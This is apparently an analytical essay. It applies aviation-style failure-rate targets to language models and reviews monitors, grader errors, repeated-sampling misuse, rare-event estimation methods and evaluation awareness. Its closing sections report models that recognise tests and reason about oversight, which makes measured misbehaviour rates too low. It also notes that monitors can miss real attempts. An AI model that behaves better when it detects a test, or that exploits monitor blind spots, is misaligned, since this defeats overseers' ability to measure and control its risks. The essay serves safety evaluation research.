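Engineers can work out an aircraft's failure conditions from a fixed list of its functions, but a model that answers any request has no such list. The EU code names certain systemic risks and directs developers to look for others, but one named risk can include many kinds of failure. Calculator hacking, which nobody had listed, appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues report that an automated search of simulated conversations would have found it before release. For GPT-5.4, they aimed to detect any new misbehaviour that occurred in at least about 0.003 per cent of conversations. At a billion conversations a day, misbehaviour just below that threshold would occur almost 30,000 times a day. Lundberg's reserve for unforeseen causes would be more useful for these models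 than in aviation, but there is no obvious way to decide its size.

A conversation is an even worse unit for measuring risk than a flight hour, because conversations vary so much. One may be a single question about cooking, while in another an agent may work on a company's software, making hundreds of tool calls to edit files, send network requests and so on. Suppose each tool call has a 10^-11 chance of causing a disaster. A conversation with 300 calls then has a risk of 3 × 10^-9, and one with no calls has no such risk. The average risk per conversation would rise as customers gave the model longer jobs, even if the model stayed the same. It would make more sense to measure risk per tool call for damage by agents, per request on a dangerous topic for misuse, and per year for loss of control.

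The ban on catastrophic single failures transfers best to AI models, because it doesn't require estimating a probability. A developer would assume that the model attempts the harmful action and show that something else, such as restricted permissions, human approval or a separate monitor, prevents the harm. Under the EU code, mitigations should withstand deliberate attack, and the code's examples include filters and gradual access. But its measure on safety mitigations does not require a second safeguard against every catastrophic failure. Such a rule would be hard to apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, because users could remove the safeguards around it.

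With two layers of protection, a developer could multiply their failure rates, as aviation does. If a model attempts something catastrophic in one conversation in 100,000, and a monitor misses one attempt in 10,000, harm occurs in one conversation in a billion. But nobody sees the attempts the monitor misses. The developer can plant artificial attempts to measure the miss rate, but the real attempts it misses may look different from the planted ones, especially if the monitor is a copy of the model it is watching.

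### A billion conversations a day

If people hold a billion conversations a day with a model, and each has a 10^-9 chance of a catastrophic failure, the expected number of catastrophes is one a day. The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63 per cent. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a million queries a day and a probability of 10^-6. Although 10^-9 per flight hour is extremely strict for one failure condition on an airliner, the same number per conversation would be useless as a limit on catastrophes at this volume of use.

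The volume of conversations makes the target easy to check. By the 3/T rule, three billion conversations without a failure are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 10^-9. The model would have that many conversations in three days, whereas the same test of an airliner system would take the entire working lives of 33,000 aircraft.

This advantage disappears if a catastrophe must be as unlikely over the model's life as over an aircraft type's. A failure condition at the 10^-9 limit has about a 9 per cent chance of ever occurring in one of those airliner fleets. A model that serves a billion conversations a day for one year handles 365 billion, so its failure rate must be about 2.5 × 10^-13 per conversation to give the same chance. Demonstrating that would take 1.2 × 10^13 conversations, or 33 years at that rate of use.

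This matches the 33 fleet lifetimes of the airliner test. Heavy use lets a developer measure a given failure rate quickly, but it also requires a lower rate, which cancels out the benefit of the extra trials.

### Why a clean record may mislead

The three-day calculation assumes that the developer notices every failure. A plane crash is hard to miss, but a harmful answer goes unnoticed until somebody reads it. Developers use other models as graders because no staff could read a billion conversations a day. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 100,000, it would produce 10,000 false alarms for each real catastrophe. If it could not recognise a certain kind of failure, three billion conversations would provide no evidence about that kind.

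Graders disagree even about common misbehaviour. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) analyses 2,583 emails between AI agents that traded with one another. The main grader classed 12.6 per cent as misaligned, while 16.6 per cent were classed as misaligned by at least one of three graders. All three missed cases that human reviewers had marked. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that an earlier grader overcounted cases of simulated murder by a factor of about two. An error of that size is tolerable for a rate of 10 per cent, and may be for 10^-9 too, given that the FAA tolerates a factor of three. The greater danger at 10^-9 is that the few cases that matter are of a kind new to the grader.

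Some harms also appear only outside the conversation. If someone uses a model's instructions to make a weapon six months later, the developer's record for those three days will still show no harm.

Deliberate misuse makes an average rate less meaningful. Aviation's calculation leaves out sabotage, but attackers may be the main source of risk for a language model, and they can keep trying. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without special tricks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6 per cent of its answers were harmful. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests received at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

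Suppose one user in a million asks for dangerous instructions, and the model gives them once in 10,000 attempts. The average failure rate over all conversations is 10^-10, a tenth of the aviation figure. But a user who asks 10,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting the instructions at least once.

Developers also change their models often. Williams and colleagues cover four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026, about one every two months. At a billion conversations a day, two months without a failure would support a rate below 5 × 10^-11 per conversation, but only for a model that was about to be replaced. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate also varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Updates to the standing instructions given to the model may explain some of the variation within a deployment.

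Copies of a model can also fail together. A rate of 10^-9 could mean one failure every day, or none for 999 days and then 1,000 in one day, when a news event or a new tool triggers a shared fault. A three-day check would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including that day. The 787's four generator control units also shared a fault that could make them fail together.

The learning from accidents that Downer describes is impossible for the largest harms, because nobody would survive an extinction to investigate it. Statistical evidence is impractical too, because by the 3/T rule it would take 300 million years without a catastrophe to show that the risk is below Russell's looser limit of 10^-8 a year.

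### Estimating rare behaviour with fewer trials

Developers would like to know about rare failures before millions of people use a model, but a short test with no failures is little help. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, describe a model that they trained further to compare two secret codes without leaking information through the time it takes. In 2,000 attempts, typically neither the original nor the retrained model failed. That bounds each failure rate at 0.15 per cent, but does not show whether the training helped. It took several hundred thousand attempts to establish that it had.

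Researchers can save effort with importance sampling. They alter the conditions to make the failure more common, count how often it happens, and then correct for the increase. If a failing output is 1,000 times as likely under the altered conditions as under normal ones, it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on tiny models with one to four layers. They estimated how often random text from a defined source would make a model choose a particular next word or word fragment. To check their estimates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, which would be impractical for a large model. Importance sampling did best. Another method split the model's internal state into two parts, assumed that the parts were independent, and recombined 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.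 Aircraft engineers also assume independence when they multiply failure rates, and in both cases the estimate can be wrong if the parts are not independent.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as exactly zero, because it never found an input that produced them. The method that assumed independence tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu proposed a third method, which reaches the rare event in stages. For example, if one in ten of the states that reach each stage passes it, the probability of passing nine stages is 10^-9. The staged method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates mattered equally. When underestimates were much worse, as they would be for a catastrophe, the method that assumed independence could be the better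 choice.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on larger models. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, sampled its answers, and corrected the result for that change. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

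Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the change that safety training made to a model, then push the model further in that direction until failures are common. They use one batch of outputs to measure the failure rate and how steeply it is changing, then extrapolate back to estimate the trained model's failure rate. This requires access to the model from before and after safety training, which outsiders seldom have for the leading commercial models.

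Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study the most dangerous requests instead of the average one. For each request they measure p, the probability that it produces the bad behaviour, and convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p). Among the riskiest requests, they find a roughly straight-line relationship between the score and the logarithm of how rare such a request is:

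log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here n means that one request in n has a score of at least ψ. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend the line. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 10^-6 probability of succeeding and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10^-5 probability. The line predicts about 3 × 10^-4 for the riskiest in 100,000 and about 2 per cent for the riskiest in a billion. A model that looked very safe in the test would therefore have some rare requests that are much more likely to succeed than any in the test.

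The table compares the results.

| Study | What it estimated | Evidence used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Single-token outputs with probabilities of 10^-9 to 10^-5 | 65,536 runs of a tiny model | Better than plain sampling |
| Jones and colleagues | The riskiest of 90,000 requests | 900 requests | Within a factor of ten in 86% of misuse forecasts |
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answers with probabilities near 10^-4 | 500 answers to a request | Similar to plain sampling with 10 to 20 times as many answers |
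| Reichherzer and colleagues | Specified failures, down to about 10^-5 | About 1,000 graded outputs | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three |

The only method in the table to reach 10^-9 did so for a single token from a tiny model. For realistic failures, the limit is about 10^-5, and researchers must specify the failure in advance. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to a thousand times the number of requests they had measured, but going from 1,000 requests to a billion requires extrapolating by a factor of a million. They also assumed that future requests would resemble the test requests, but attackers have a strong incentive to send different ones.

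These methods are still an advance, because a company that can measure a failure rate of 10^-5 with 1,000 outputs can compare two versions of a safeguard in an afternoon.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in a test than in real use because it can sometimes detect that it is being tested, whereas a pump behaves the same way on a test bench as in an aircraft under the same conditions. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked it to classify each as a test or real use. It correctly classified at least 98.9 per cent of the records from every type of conventional test, and misclassified 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

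A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also read the model's reasoning while it worked. In two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, it reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62 and 76 per cent of cases, compared with 0.12 per cent in real use. It explicitly said that its alignment was being tested in 1.2 and 26.8 per cent of cases, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use. According to the graders, such thoughts affected its decisions more often in these tests than in simulated real conversations.

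This could make a measured failure rate far too low. If a model recognised 99 per cent of tests and always behaved well in those, a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would appear as one in 100,000. More tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error, because the model would recognise most of those tests too. The evidence from GPT-5.2 does not show an effect this large, but a developer who claims a very low rate has to rule it out.

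OpenAI responded by making the test resemble real use. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. On all three measures of test recognition, the results were within a factor of 2.6 of those from real use. Coding agents are harder to test this way because they depend on files and outside services. When another model simulated these with little information, a judge mistook the simulation for real use only 11.6 per cent of the time. With aids including the original code and records of earlier tool responses, this rose to 49.5 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing.

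The simulated conversations also gave useful forecasts of misbehaviour, generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84 per cent of the time. But the researchers predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 21 times higher. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming the same rates as for the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed.

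The method also can't reliably detect very rare failures. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million. The chance of seeing it is about 10 per cent. To find such failures sooner, testers have to concentrate on dangerous situations that seldom arise in ordinary use, but these are the situations a model is most likely to recognise as tests.
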